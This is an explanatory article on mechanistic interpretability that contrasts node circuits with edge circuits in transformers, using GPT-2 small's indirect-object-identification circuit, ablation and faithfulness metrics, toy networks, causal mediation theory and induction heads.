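# Node-level and edge-level circuits in neural network interpretability

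## Components, connections and ablation in a transformer

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field of machine learning, try to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs by studying its internal parts as well as its behaviour. Much of this work concerns circuits, which are parts of a network that researchers claim are responsible for one particular behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence correctly. Researchers can specify a circuit by which components they keep (a node circuit) or which connections between components they keep (an edge circuit). This choice affects how large the circuit looks, how well it scores and what it explains.

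Most of the evidence on this choice comes from transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, and above all from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has only about 117 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so researchers can test its connections one at a time. On larger models, this soon takes too much computation.

### The residual stream

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. At each token's position, a transformer starts with a vector called the embedding, which encodes the token and its place in the text. GPT-2 small then passes this vector through 12 layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small conventional neural network), and each head and MLP computes a new vector and adds it to the current one. After the last layer,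 the model converts the resulting vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the model gives that token a higher probability of coming next.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. The stream does no processing of its own. Components read from it by multiplying it by a matrix and write to it by adding a vector.

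Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. Each head has three inputs, a query, a key and a value, which it takes from the residual stream through separate matrices. For each position, the head compares that position's query with the keys at the same position and all earlier ones, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. Researchers say that a head "attends to" the positions with large weights. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the query's position. Queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from, and values determine what information the head moves. An earlier component that affects only a head's query can therefore change where the head attends without changing the value at any position.

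Textbooks usually describe an attention layer as concatenating the outputs of its heads and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to each head multiplying its own output by its own slice of the matrix and adding the result to the residual stream independently, so we can treat each head as a separate component. An MLP layer is simpler, with one input and one output, and it processes each position separately.

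Before each component reads the stream, layer normalisation rescales it by a factor that depends on the whole sum. Changing one contribution to the sum therefore also slightly changes how strongly a later component receives all the others. Elhage and colleagues leave layer normalisation out of their analysis because, apart from this variable factor, it folds into the neighbouring weights.

### The network as a graph

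The usual diagram of a transformer shows a single trunk, the residual stream, with components branching off and rejoining it. Because the trunk is only a sum, there is another way to draw the same network. Write z(u) for the output of a component u. Then, for any component v,

input to v = sum of z(u) over all components u that come before v.

Each term in that sum is a direct connection from one component to another. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call this the "factorized" view, in which every node has an edge from every node before it. This view doesn't change what the network computes, but an experimenter can now change z(u) only where it enters v. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes circuit discovery as selecting edges in such a graph.

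In GPT-2 small, the 158 nodes are the 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers), the 12 MLP layers, the input embedding and the output. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so no edges connect them, but the MLP layer runs after the heads in its own layer and receives their outputs. With layers numbered from 0 to 11, a head in layer *l* can receive the embedding plus 13 outputs (12 heads and an MLP) from each earlier layer, or 1 + 13*l* in total. Summed over the 12 layers, that is 870. Each layer has 36 head inputs, three for each of its 12 heads.

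| Edges ending at | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value inputs of heads | 36 × 870 | 31,320 |
| MLP layers | 13 + 26 + … + 156 | 1,014 |
| Output | 1 + 144 + 12 | 157 |
| Total | | 32,491 |

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the same total for the model. About 96% of the edges end at attention heads, largely because each head's three inputs are counted separately. Counting one input per head would give 11,611 edges. Edge counts depend on such conventions, and Miller and colleagues note that their software and an earlier package produce different totals for equivalent graphs.

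Researchers also choose how finely to divide the model into nodes and edges. Other studies use whole layers or single neurons as nodes. Each edge in the count above covers every token position, although some researchers prefer to give each position its own set of edges.

### Ablation

Researchers test whether a component or connection matters for a particular behaviour, most often indirect object identification (IOI). The model receives a prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the store ..." and should continue with "Mary". Picking the name that appears only once gives the correct answer. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* and generated their prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects.

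The basic experiment is ablation. While the model runs on a prompt, the researcher replaces an activation with a value that lacks the information under study, lets the later components recompute from the altered sum, and observes the effect on the output. The choice of replacement value is not obvious.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. It is easy to do, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the average output of an earlier one as a constant offset, and removing that offset can break the model for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

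They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. The average keeps what is constant across the set and discards what varies. Their reference prompts had the same templates but three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Averaging over ordinary IOI prompts would not have worked as well, because each of them repeats a name, so the average would still contain the information about repetition that the model uses to do the task.

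A third option is to take the value from a corrupted input, which is the original prompt changed so that its answer is no longer correct. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which makes "John" and "Mary" about equally likely. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, stores the activations and inserts them into the run on the original prompt. This method is also called resample ablation or activation patching. Its advantage is that the model really produces the inserted values.

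The value used to replace an ablated activation can determine which edges belong in a circuit. Miller and colleagues show this with a toy transformer, compiled from a short program, that reports at each position the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The model uses one edge, from the input to an attention head, only for information about token positions. Positions are the same on every prompt, so replacing the edge's values with those from another prompt preserves this information, and the circuit can omit the edge. Replacing them with zeros removes the information, so the circuit must include the edge. Similarly, under zero ablation, a circuit for IOI must include the mechanism for deciding that a name should come next. Mean ablation leaves that decision intact, so the circuit only has to account for which name is chosen. Calling something "the circuit" for a task without stating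 the ablation therefore leaves part of the task unspecified.

### Logit difference and faithfulness

Performance on IOI is usually measured by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name. The model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of cases. Comparing only the two names is a lenient test because it ignores every other word the model might produce. The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reported that the model was 79.7% accurate on the paper's own IOI prompts. The leniency mostly helps when studying circuits, because it isolates the choice between the names.

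Faithfulness expresses how much of the full model's behaviour remains when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit),

where each term is a logit difference and the "empty circuit" is the model with every component ablated. Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the empty circuit 1.0 and the circuit 3.4. Faithfulness is then 2.4 / 3.0, or 80%. Dividing 3.4 by 4.0 would give 85%, but this credits the circuit with a point that the model scores with nothing left in it. When the ablation values come from corrupted inputs, the empty circuit is the same thing as the model's run on the corrupted prompt, so that 0% means "no better than the corrupted run" and 100% means "as good as the full model".

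The score can fall outside the range of 0 to 100%. Without the components that work against the correct answer, a circuit can outperform the full model and score above 100%, and a circuit that favours the wrong name can score below zero. If the aim is to explain what the model does, a score above 100% is also an error.

### The 26-head circuit for IOI

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. They looked first for heads whose output directly affected the logits, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on back towards the input. At each step they ran the model on an IOI prompt, but fed a chosen later component one head's output from a three-name prompt, and measured how far the logit difference fell. They also examined where each head attended and what it copied. The circuit they found has 26 heads in seven groups. In the usual notation, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both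 heads and layers numbered from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", use that information to signal the repetition by another route |
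| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when the name movers are out of action |

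The S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, "John") act through the name movers' queries. Their output mainly encodes where the repeated name first appeared and, to a lesser degree, which name it was. When the researchers replaced these four heads' outputs with outputs from prompts in which both pieces of information pointed to the wrong name, the average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so "John" now had a higher logit than "Mary" by about as much as "Mary" had led before.

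Surprisingly, ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, called backup heads, took over their function. Ablation can therefore make a component look dispensable even when it produces most of the effect in normal operation.

With everything outside the 26 heads ablated, the logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. Wang and colleagues report this as 87% of the full model's performance, which is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, without subtracting the score of an empty circuit. Miller and colleagues later obtained very different percentages for the same circuit by changing the ablation. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative groups, came closer to the full model, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the model's. The negative heads help explain why a larger circuit can score worse, because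 removing only those two from the 26 raised the logit difference to 4.07.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a harder test. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two did when the removed heads were chosen at random or as whole groups. But a search for the most damaging selections found some that left the two 3.09 apart, a gap almost as large as the effect the circuit is meant to explain.

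The 26-head circuit also omits the MLP layers, although Wang and colleagues kept all 12 running throughout. They reasoned that the task consists of moving information between positions, which only heads can do. Yet ablating the first MLP layer reversed the sign of the logit difference, and ablating all the others together lowered it to −1.1.

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues place this work among the first studies to apply circuit analysis to language models. Wang and colleagues noted that GPT-2 small was orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of 2022. Some of their result has held up in GPT-2 Medium, the next size up, where *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit. Mueller and colleagues now include IOI in tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, though they caution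 that GPT-2 small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data.

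## What a node circuit and an edge circuit each claim

Researchers often write a circuit as a pair, a set of nodes and the edges that join them, as in the definition of an extracted circuit in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026). This notation doesn't show whether the edges were chosen one by one or included automatically with the nodes. The claim about the network differs between the two cases because the researcher overwrites different things when testing the circuit.

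### The two definitions

We fix a graph of the model, an original prompt and an ablation. As before, z(u) is the output of node u. We write z′(u) for its ablated value, such as its output on the corrupted prompt.

A node circuit is a set S of nodes to keep. To run it, the researcher gives the model the original prompt and replaces the output of every node outside S with its ablated value, for all the later nodes that read it. The nodes in S compute as usual from whatever reaches them. For any node v,

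input to v = sum of z(u) over earlier nodes u in S + sum of z′(u) over earlier nodes u outside S.

Each node either keeps its true output or loses it, and all its readers receive the same thing.

An edge circuit is a set C of edges to keep. In the formula that Hanna and colleagues give,

input to v = sum of z(u) over edges u→v in C + sum of z′(u) over edges u→v not in C.

When an edge is removed, only the node it leads to receives the ablated value, so node u can send its true output to one later node and an ablated output to another. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) defines the output of a subgraph in the same way, with every missing edge taking its value from the corrupted prompt.

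In both formulas, z(u) is the output of u on the current run. This can differ from its output in the intact model, because some of the inputs to u may be ablated. If a researcher instead ran the corrupted prompt and pasted in the kept nodes' outputs from the intact model, information from the original prompt would get in through edges outside the circuit. As Miller and colleagues point out, this happens because the rest of the network helped to produce those outputs.

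### Every node circuit is an edge circuit

Suppose a set of nodes S includes the input embedding and the output, and let C be the induced edges, meaning all edges with both ends in S. The node circuit S and the edge circuit C produce identical logits on every prompt if both use the same ablated values. This can be proved by going through the nodes in the order the model computes them.

1. The input embedding receives nothing from other nodes. Both runs use the same prompt, so its output is the same in both.
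2. Take a later node v in S, and suppose that all earlier nodes in S have the same outputs in both runs. In the node run, v receives the true outputs of the earlier nodes in S and the ablated outputs of the rest. In the edge run, C contains the edge u→v exactly when u is in S, because v is in S already. So v again receives true outputs from the nodes in S and ablated outputs from the rest. The two sums agree term by term, and v computes the same output from them. Layer normalisation changes nothing here, since it acts on the sum.
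3. Repeating step 2 for each node of S in turn eventually reaches the output, so the logits agree.

The nodes outside S may compute different values in the two runs. In the edge run they receive only ablated values, while in the node run they may receive some true ones before the researcher overwrites their outputs. But in both runs every edge leaving them carries an ablated value, so nothing they compute reaches the logits.

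Edges entering the outside nodes therefore don't matter, and we can add them to C or leave them out. This means that a common test, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls source-level evaluation, tests a node circuit even if the search selected individual edges. The researcher takes the selected edges, finds every node where at least one of them starts, and keeps all the outgoing edges of those nodes. Some of these edges end at nodes whose own outputs the researcher ablates, so they have no effect, and the rest are exactly the edges of a node circuit.

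### Not every edge circuit is a node circuit

A network with four nodes can show this. It has an input I, two components A and B, and an output O, with an edge from each node to every later one, making six edges. A doubles its input, B squares the sum of its inputs, and O adds its inputs. On the original prompt, I has the value 1, so A gives 2, B gives (1 + 2)² = 9, and O gives 1 + 2 + 9 = 12. On the corrupted prompt, every node has the value 0, so ablating a value means replacing it with 0. Every circuit keeps I and O, so there are four possible node circuits.

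| Nodes kept | Induced edges | Output |
|---|---|---|
| I, A, B, O | All six | 1 + 2 + 9 = 12 |
| I, A, O | I→A, I→O, A→O | 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 |
| I, B, O | I→B, I→O, B→O | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
| I, O | I→O | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |

If we remove only the edge A→O, B still receives 2 from A and gives 9, but O receives 0 from A, so the output is 10. No node circuit gives 10, because a node circuit either supplies A's output to both B and O or removes it from both.

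There are also far more possible edge circuits than node circuits. A graph with n nodes and m edges has 2ⁿ sets of nodes and 2ᵐ sets of edges. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that m grows with the square of n. For GPT-2 small, with 158 nodes and 32,491 edges, the number of node sets has 48 digits and the number of edge sets has 9,781.

This comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because different edge sets can describe the same circuit. For example, an edge into B has no effect if no edge out of B is kept. Hanna and colleagues therefore prune their circuits by repeatedly deleting nodes that have no kept inputs or no kept outputs. In the four-node network, pruning reduces the 64 edge sets to 16 different edge circuits, compared with four node circuits. In GPT-2 small, pruning makes little difference. If we keep all edges leaving the embedding and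 all edges entering the output, each of the other 31,890 edges lies on a complete route from input to output. We can then keep or remove each of them independently, so there are at least 2 to the power of 31,890 different circuits that pruning doesn't change.

### What each claim leaves open

A node circuit is a claim that certain parts of a model suffice for a behaviour. The claim for an edge circuit is stronger, because it also specifies which connections between those parts suffice. Testing a node circuit leaves all the connections among the kept parts in place, so it doesn't show which of them the model needs.

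The IOI circuit shows how easily the two get mixed up. Wang and colleagues described a particular wiring, in which the S-inhibition heads act through the queries of the name movers. But they got their 87% figure by ablating nodes, which left intact every connection among the 26 heads, including the one from previous token head 2.2 straight to name mover 9.9, which has no part in their explanation. Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers who specify a circuit by its edges also test it by ablating edges. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has the same mismatch, since it defines a circuit as a set of nodes and edges, but its formula for running one only sets the nodes outside the circuit to their means.

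If a node circuit is faithful, the proof above shows that the edge circuit consisting of its induced edges is also faithful. But the nodes of a faithful edge circuit may not form a faithful node circuit, because restoring the missing connections between them can change the output, as restoring A→O changed it from 10 to 12.

Converting a node result into edges also adds untested claims. Conmy and colleagues compared search methods, two of which scored nodes, and turned those scores into edge circuits by including every edge between two sufficiently important nodes. Miller and colleagues object that two nodes can each be important while the edge between them is not. The induced edges reproduce the node circuit's behaviour exactly, but that is no evidence that the model needs each of them.

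In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) treat a claim that certain pieces of a network suffice as having four parts: a graph, a set of important pieces within it, a distribution of prompt pairs, and a measure of how far two outputs differ. In the strictest version, the output would not change at all on any pair. They found this too demanding for modern networks, because researchers would have to restrict the prompts severely or count nearly every piece as important. They therefore accept a small average difference, which still allows large errors on some prompts.

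Node circuits and edge circuits are both claims about where a behaviour happens, not about what the parts compute. Even if a circuit is sufficient for a task, the model may have other ways to do it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* therefore also measures completeness, by ablating the circuit and checking whether performance falls as far as it does when the whole network is ablated.

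### How finely to divide the inputs

The meaning of an edge depends on which input it connects to. If each attention head has a single input, keeping the edge from an earlier node to a head means only that the head needs that node's output in some way. If the head's query, key and value have separate inputs, that edge becomes three, each of which can be kept or removed, so there are eight possible combinations instead of two. A researcher can then claim that the earlier node affects only the head's query, and therefore which positions the head attends to. The explanation of the S-inhibition heads is a claim of this kind, and a graph with one input per head cannot express it.

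The coarser edge circuits are a special case of the finer ones in which a node's connections to a head's query, key and value are either all present or all absent. Node circuits are likewise a special case of edge circuits.

Current studies differ on whether to separate a head's query, key and value inputs. Miller and colleagues separate them. Bayat Makou and colleagues report 11,467 edges for Pythia-160m, which corresponds to one input per head. Pythia-160m has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small but 144 fewer edges under this convention, because each Pythia layer runs its heads and MLP in parallel, so none of its 144 heads has an edge to the MLP in its own layer. Separating the three inputs would raise the Pythia figure to 32,347. An edge circuit from Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore specifies less per edge than one from Miller and colleagues.

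The division of a model into nodes and edges can change between finding a circuit and grading it. InterpBench, a benchmark of small transformers with known circuits, merges the query, key and value connections for evaluation, but *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) counts circuit edges before this merge. After merging, a proposed circuit that picks the wrong input of the right head can look correct. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* notes that the available nodes and edges can change even when the same broad route through the model is present, and one of its own circuit types has no separate query and key nodes.

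### The origin in causal inference

The distinction between nodes and edges is older than circuit research. Statisticians and epidemiologists needed it to separate the different ways one thing causes another. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis, so the pill has a harmful direct effect and a protective indirect one. We can isolate the direct effect by holding pregnancy fixed. We can't isolate the indirect effect the same way, because the direct connection from pill to thrombosis has no variable on it to hold fixed.

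Pearl's solution is to change what each mechanism receives. Thrombosis responds as if the woman had not taken the pill, while pregnancy responds as if she had. In general, each variable receives current values along a chosen set of edges, and along all other edges it receives the values that would have occurred under a reference condition. This is the formula for an edge circuit when the reference condition is the corrupted prompt. Pearl's worked example isolates the route X→Z→W→Y in a graph that also contains X→W and Z→Y. Z has to send its current value to W and its reference value to Y, as A did in the four-node network.

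Pearl defines the effect transmitted by the chosen edges as the outcome in this modified system minus the outcome under the reference condition. For a circuit, this effect is the circuit's logit difference minus the empty circuit's, which is the numerator of faithfulness. The denominator is Pearl's total effect. On a single pair of prompts, the faithfulness of an edge circuit is therefore the share of the total effect that its edges transmit.

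In *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014) describe interventions on nodes as a special case of interventions on edges, which are in turn a special case of interventions on paths. They illustrate an edge intervention with nicotine-free cigarettes. If smoking affected heart disease only through nicotine, these cigarettes would have the same effect on the heart as not smoking, but the other consequences of smoking would remain. An edge intervention reduces to a node intervention exactly when it satisfies a condition they call node consistency. For circuits, this means that each node's outgoing edges, ignoring any that can no longer affect the output, are either all kept or all removed.

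In medicine, estimating the effect of an edge intervention requires knowing how the same patient would respond under two conflicting treatments, which node interventions don't require. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen show that this takes assumptions that experiments generally cannot test, though they mention logic gates in a digital circuit as a possible exception. A neural network is an exception for the same reason, since a researcher can run the same model on both prompts, store every activation and combine them at will. Edge interventions on a network take more computation than node interventions but need no extra assumptions.

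Whether a claim concerns nodes or edges depends on how the graph is drawn. Adding a node to every edge of a transformer's graph that only copies its input would turn every edge circuit into a node circuit on a much larger graph, which would remove the need for edge interventions. Pearl discusses a similar change, making "the effect of treatment on headache" a variable in its own right, and rejects it as unnatural. He nevertheless considers selecting a mechanism's inputs more fundamental to causation than setting its output, which would make edge ablation more basic than node ablation.

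Miller and colleagues apply the same hierarchy to transformers as node, edge and branch ablation, where a branch is a whole path from input to output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show how to test claims about such paths. These claims can treat the same edge differently depending on which path it is part of. However, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the test impractical.

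## Routing that a node circuit cannot state

A component may help a model reach the right answer through one later component and hurt it through another. To describe this, a circuit must specify the component's routing, meaning which later nodes its output has to reach for the behaviour to occur. A node circuit can't do this because every later node that reads from a given node receives the same output. In a small enough network, we can list every node circuit and see exactly what they can't describe.

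### One source with two opposite effects

The network has two sources, u and t. Both equal 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Two later nodes read them, and the output y adds the results:

v = 3u

w = 2t − u

y = v + w

This gives five edges: u→v, u→w, t→w, v→y and w→y. On the original prompt v is 3 and w is 1, so y is 4. On the corrupted prompt every node is 0.

Every node circuit keeps y, which leaves 16 ways to choose among the other four nodes.

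| Nodes kept besides y | y receives from v | y receives from w | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| u, t, v, w | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| u, v (with or without t) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| u, v, w | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| t, w (with or without v) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| u, t, w | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| u, w | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Any of the other eight sets | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the node circuits gives 5. But if we remove only the edge u→w, v is still 3 and w becomes 2, so y is 5. Once we prune edges that have no effect, the network has eight different edge circuits. Node circuits can reproduce all of them except the one that removes only u→w, because a node circuit that keeps u, t, v and w also keeps u→w.

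We need the missing circuit to describe what u does. Removing u→v lowers y from 4 to 1, so u contributes 3 through v. Removing u→w raises y from 4 to 5, so u contributes −1 through w. Ablating node u lowers y from 4 to 2, which gives only the total of these two effects. The total would be the same if u contributed 2 through v and nothing through w. The claim that u raises y through v and lowers it through w is therefore a claim about edges.

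We could still work out both effects by comparing several node circuits. Keeping only u and v gives 3, and keeping only u and w gives −1. This works here because each route from u has its own node to ablate and the network only adds. If u also had a direct edge to y, that route would have no node of its own to ablate. If y multiplied its inputs, the effect of one route would depend on whether the other was ablated. So node experiments can sometimes provide evidence for a claim about edges, although no single node circuit can represent that claim.

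### The same four nodes with different wiring

Two networks can have the same node circuit but compute different functions. Suppose both have sources a and b, later nodes c and d, and the output y = c² × d. In the first network, c copies a and d copies b, so y = a²b. In the second, c copies b and d copies a, so y = ab².

Let a and b be 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Both networks then output 1, and ablating any of the four nodes reduces the output to 0. A search over nodes would return the same circuit, {a, b, c, d}, for both.

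Testing more prompts doesn't separate these circuits. In both networks, for any nonzero values of a and b, keeping all four nodes gives a faithfulness of 100% and keeping fewer gives 0%. Yet when a is 2 and b is 3, the first network outputs 12 and the second outputs 18. Edge circuits distinguish the networks because the first needs a→c and b→d, while the second needs a→d and b→c.

In a transformer, every component has an edge from every earlier one, so the effective wiring depends on the weights. Elhage and colleagues describe this wiring with "virtual weights", the product of the matrix one component uses to write to the residual stream and the matrix a later one uses to read from it. An attention head reads and writes only a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so one head can easily write where another doesn't read. Two heads can therefore belong to the same circuit without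 passing anything to each other.

### Induction

The best-known example of routing between attention heads is induction, the completion of a repeated pattern. If a text contains A followed by B, and later contains A again, the model predicts B. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it predicts "sat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, attribute this to two heads in different layers:

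1. The earlier head, called a previous-token head, attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token. The position of "sat" now contains the information that "cat" came just before.
2. The later head, called the induction head, forms a query from the current token, which is the second "cat". It forms its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at "sat" matches the query, and the head attends to "sat".
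3. The induction head copies "sat" and raises its logit.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers. At first, the positions of "sat" and the second "cat" share no information, so one layer has to copy information about the first "cat" to the position of "sat" before another layer can match it with the second "cat".

The method works only because the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys, an arrangement called K-composition. The same two heads would behave differently if that output entered the queries or values instead. If it entered the queries, the later head at the second "cat" would attend to tokens matching "The", the word before "cat". If it entered the values, the later head could still match the second "cat" with the first, but it would copy the word before the first "cat" and so predict "The".

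A node circuit for induction would consist of the previous-token head and the induction head, with all connections between them intact, and would be the same for all three versions. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* trains a model with only two layers, one head in each and no MLPs. A node circuit for induction in that model would contain every head, so it would rule nothing out. An edge circuit with separate query, key and value inputs could show that the first head's output has to reach the second head's keys.

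*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes another way to do induction, in which the earlier head is a duplicate-token head. This head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position. The later head uses this position in its query to find the token that came next. This is called Q-composition. The later head attends to the same token as before, but the information that guides it arrives through a different input.

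Much of the evidence on induction heads comes from node experiments. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In small models, ablating induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, which they measured by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near its start. This is good evidence that the heads matter, but it doesn't test the connection into their keys. They also defined induction heads by behaviour, because analysing the weights is much harder in larger models with MLPs. When given repeated random tokens, an induction head has to attend to the token that followed the current token last time and raise that token's logit.

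Wang and colleagues tested the connection in GPT-2 small by looking for heads that affected the IOI task through the keys of the induction heads. They found two, previous token heads 2.2 and 4.11. When they repeated the experiment on the queries, no head had a significant effect. The induction heads therefore seem to rely on K-composition in this model and on this task.

### The S-inhibition heads

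Wang and colleagues used the same method, path patching, to establish that the S-inhibition heads act on the queries of the name movers. For each earlier head, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and on a matching prompt with three unrelated names, and store the activations from both.
2. Run the IOI prompt again, giving the earlier head its output from the three-name prompt and fixing every other head at its original output. Record the queries that the name movers would now compute.
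3. Run the IOI prompt once more, replace only those queries, and let all later components recompute.

Fixing the other heads in the second step stops the change from reaching the name movers through those heads. The four S-inhibition heads caused a significant drop in the logit difference, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Patching all four together also made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", as the explanation predicts.

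The experiment doesn't fully isolate the connection between the two heads, because Wang and colleagues let the MLPs between them recompute, and a change could also travel through those MLPs. Miller and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues treated only attention heads as nodes and counted the MLPs as part of the direct path. In a graph where MLPs are also nodes, one of these patches covers multiple paths.

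"Interpretability in the Wild" also didn't compare the name movers' three inputs (queries, keys and values). It tested only the queries. It left out the values because the name movers appeared simply to copy the tokens they attended to, and the keys because "Mary" comes early in the sentence, where a key can contain little information about the task. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment shows only that the queries matter and doesn't rule out a role for the keys or values.

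Even so, it shows something that their node experiment couldn't. In that experiment, they replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with misleading ones, which every later component received, and the model then gave "John" the higher score. That result alone is also consistent with the S-inhibition heads changing the name movers' values or writing directly to the output.

A node circuit of the 26 IOI heads keeps 885 head-to-head connections, counting query, key and value inputs separately. These include connections from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' keys and values as well as their queries.

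The IOI circuit also contains a real counterpart to the source u. Duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 help the model through the values of the S-inhibition heads, but Wang and colleagues found that they hurt it through the keys of the same heads. Both effects run between the same groups of heads, so even an edge circuit would miss the difference if it gave each head only one input.

Heads in the same group can also act by different routes, and a node circuit does not record the difference. Of the four induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9 affect the S-inhibition heads' values, while 5.8 and 5.9 affect their keys. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second pair amplifies the signal from the first.

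### When the nodes stay and the edges change

A model might adapt to a new task or a new kind of prompt by connecting the same components differently. Two studies report this pattern, though both results depend partly on how the researchers counted.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the IOI circuit on prompts on which it should fail. The algorithm Wang and colleagues proposed removes the repeated name and outputs the remaining one. Nainani and colleagues also repeated the other name by inserting "Mary was happy" just before the part where John gives the drink. Both names then occur twice, so the algorithm has no name left to output. In a second variant, "Mary" occurs three times. They generated 200 prompts of each kind.

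GPT-2 small still preferred the correct name on average, but less strongly. Surprisingly, the original circuit hardly got worse, so it did much better than the model it was meant to explain.

| | Original prompts | "Mary" twice | "Mary" three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 3.48 | 2.12 | 1.23 |
| Original circuit's logit difference | 3.12 | 2.72 | 3.17 |
| New circuit's logit difference | – | 1.62 | 0.97 |
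| Heads in the circuit for these prompts | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Edges in the circuit for these prompts | 110 | 120 | 130 |

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to its missing edges. In the original circuit, the second "John" is the only token with a route through the duplicate token heads to the end of the sentence. The test ablates the routes from all other tokens. The circuit therefore receives information that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is, so it always suppresses "John", which happens to be correct. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much.

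They then searched for new circuits on the new prompts. These contained all the original heads and edges, plus ten edges for each extra "Mary", which let the same heads detect that "Mary" is repeated too. The researchers score a circuit by dividing its logit difference by the model's. This score fell from 129% to 77% on the first variant and from 259% to 79% on the second. The new circuits had 100% node overlap with the original, and their edge overlap was 92% and 85%.

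These percentages depend on what counts as a node. This study defines edges at particular tokens but counts each head as one node across all positions. Wang and colleagues had tested their circuit with a separate node for each head at each position. By that count, a duplicate token head at the second "Mary" would be a new node, and the node overlap would also fall below 100%. If edges covered all positions, as in most automated searches, the connection from the input to that head would already have been in the circuit. The finding that the same heads handle a second repeated name doesn't depend on this choice, but the contrast between stable nodes and changing edges does.

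The result also counts against edge circuits in one respect, because the claim about the 110 edges was more specific than the claim about the 26 heads, and it was the one that failed on new prompts. But keeping every route open isn't a simple fix, since Nainani and colleagues found that adding paths from some of the other tokens made the circuit perform worse.

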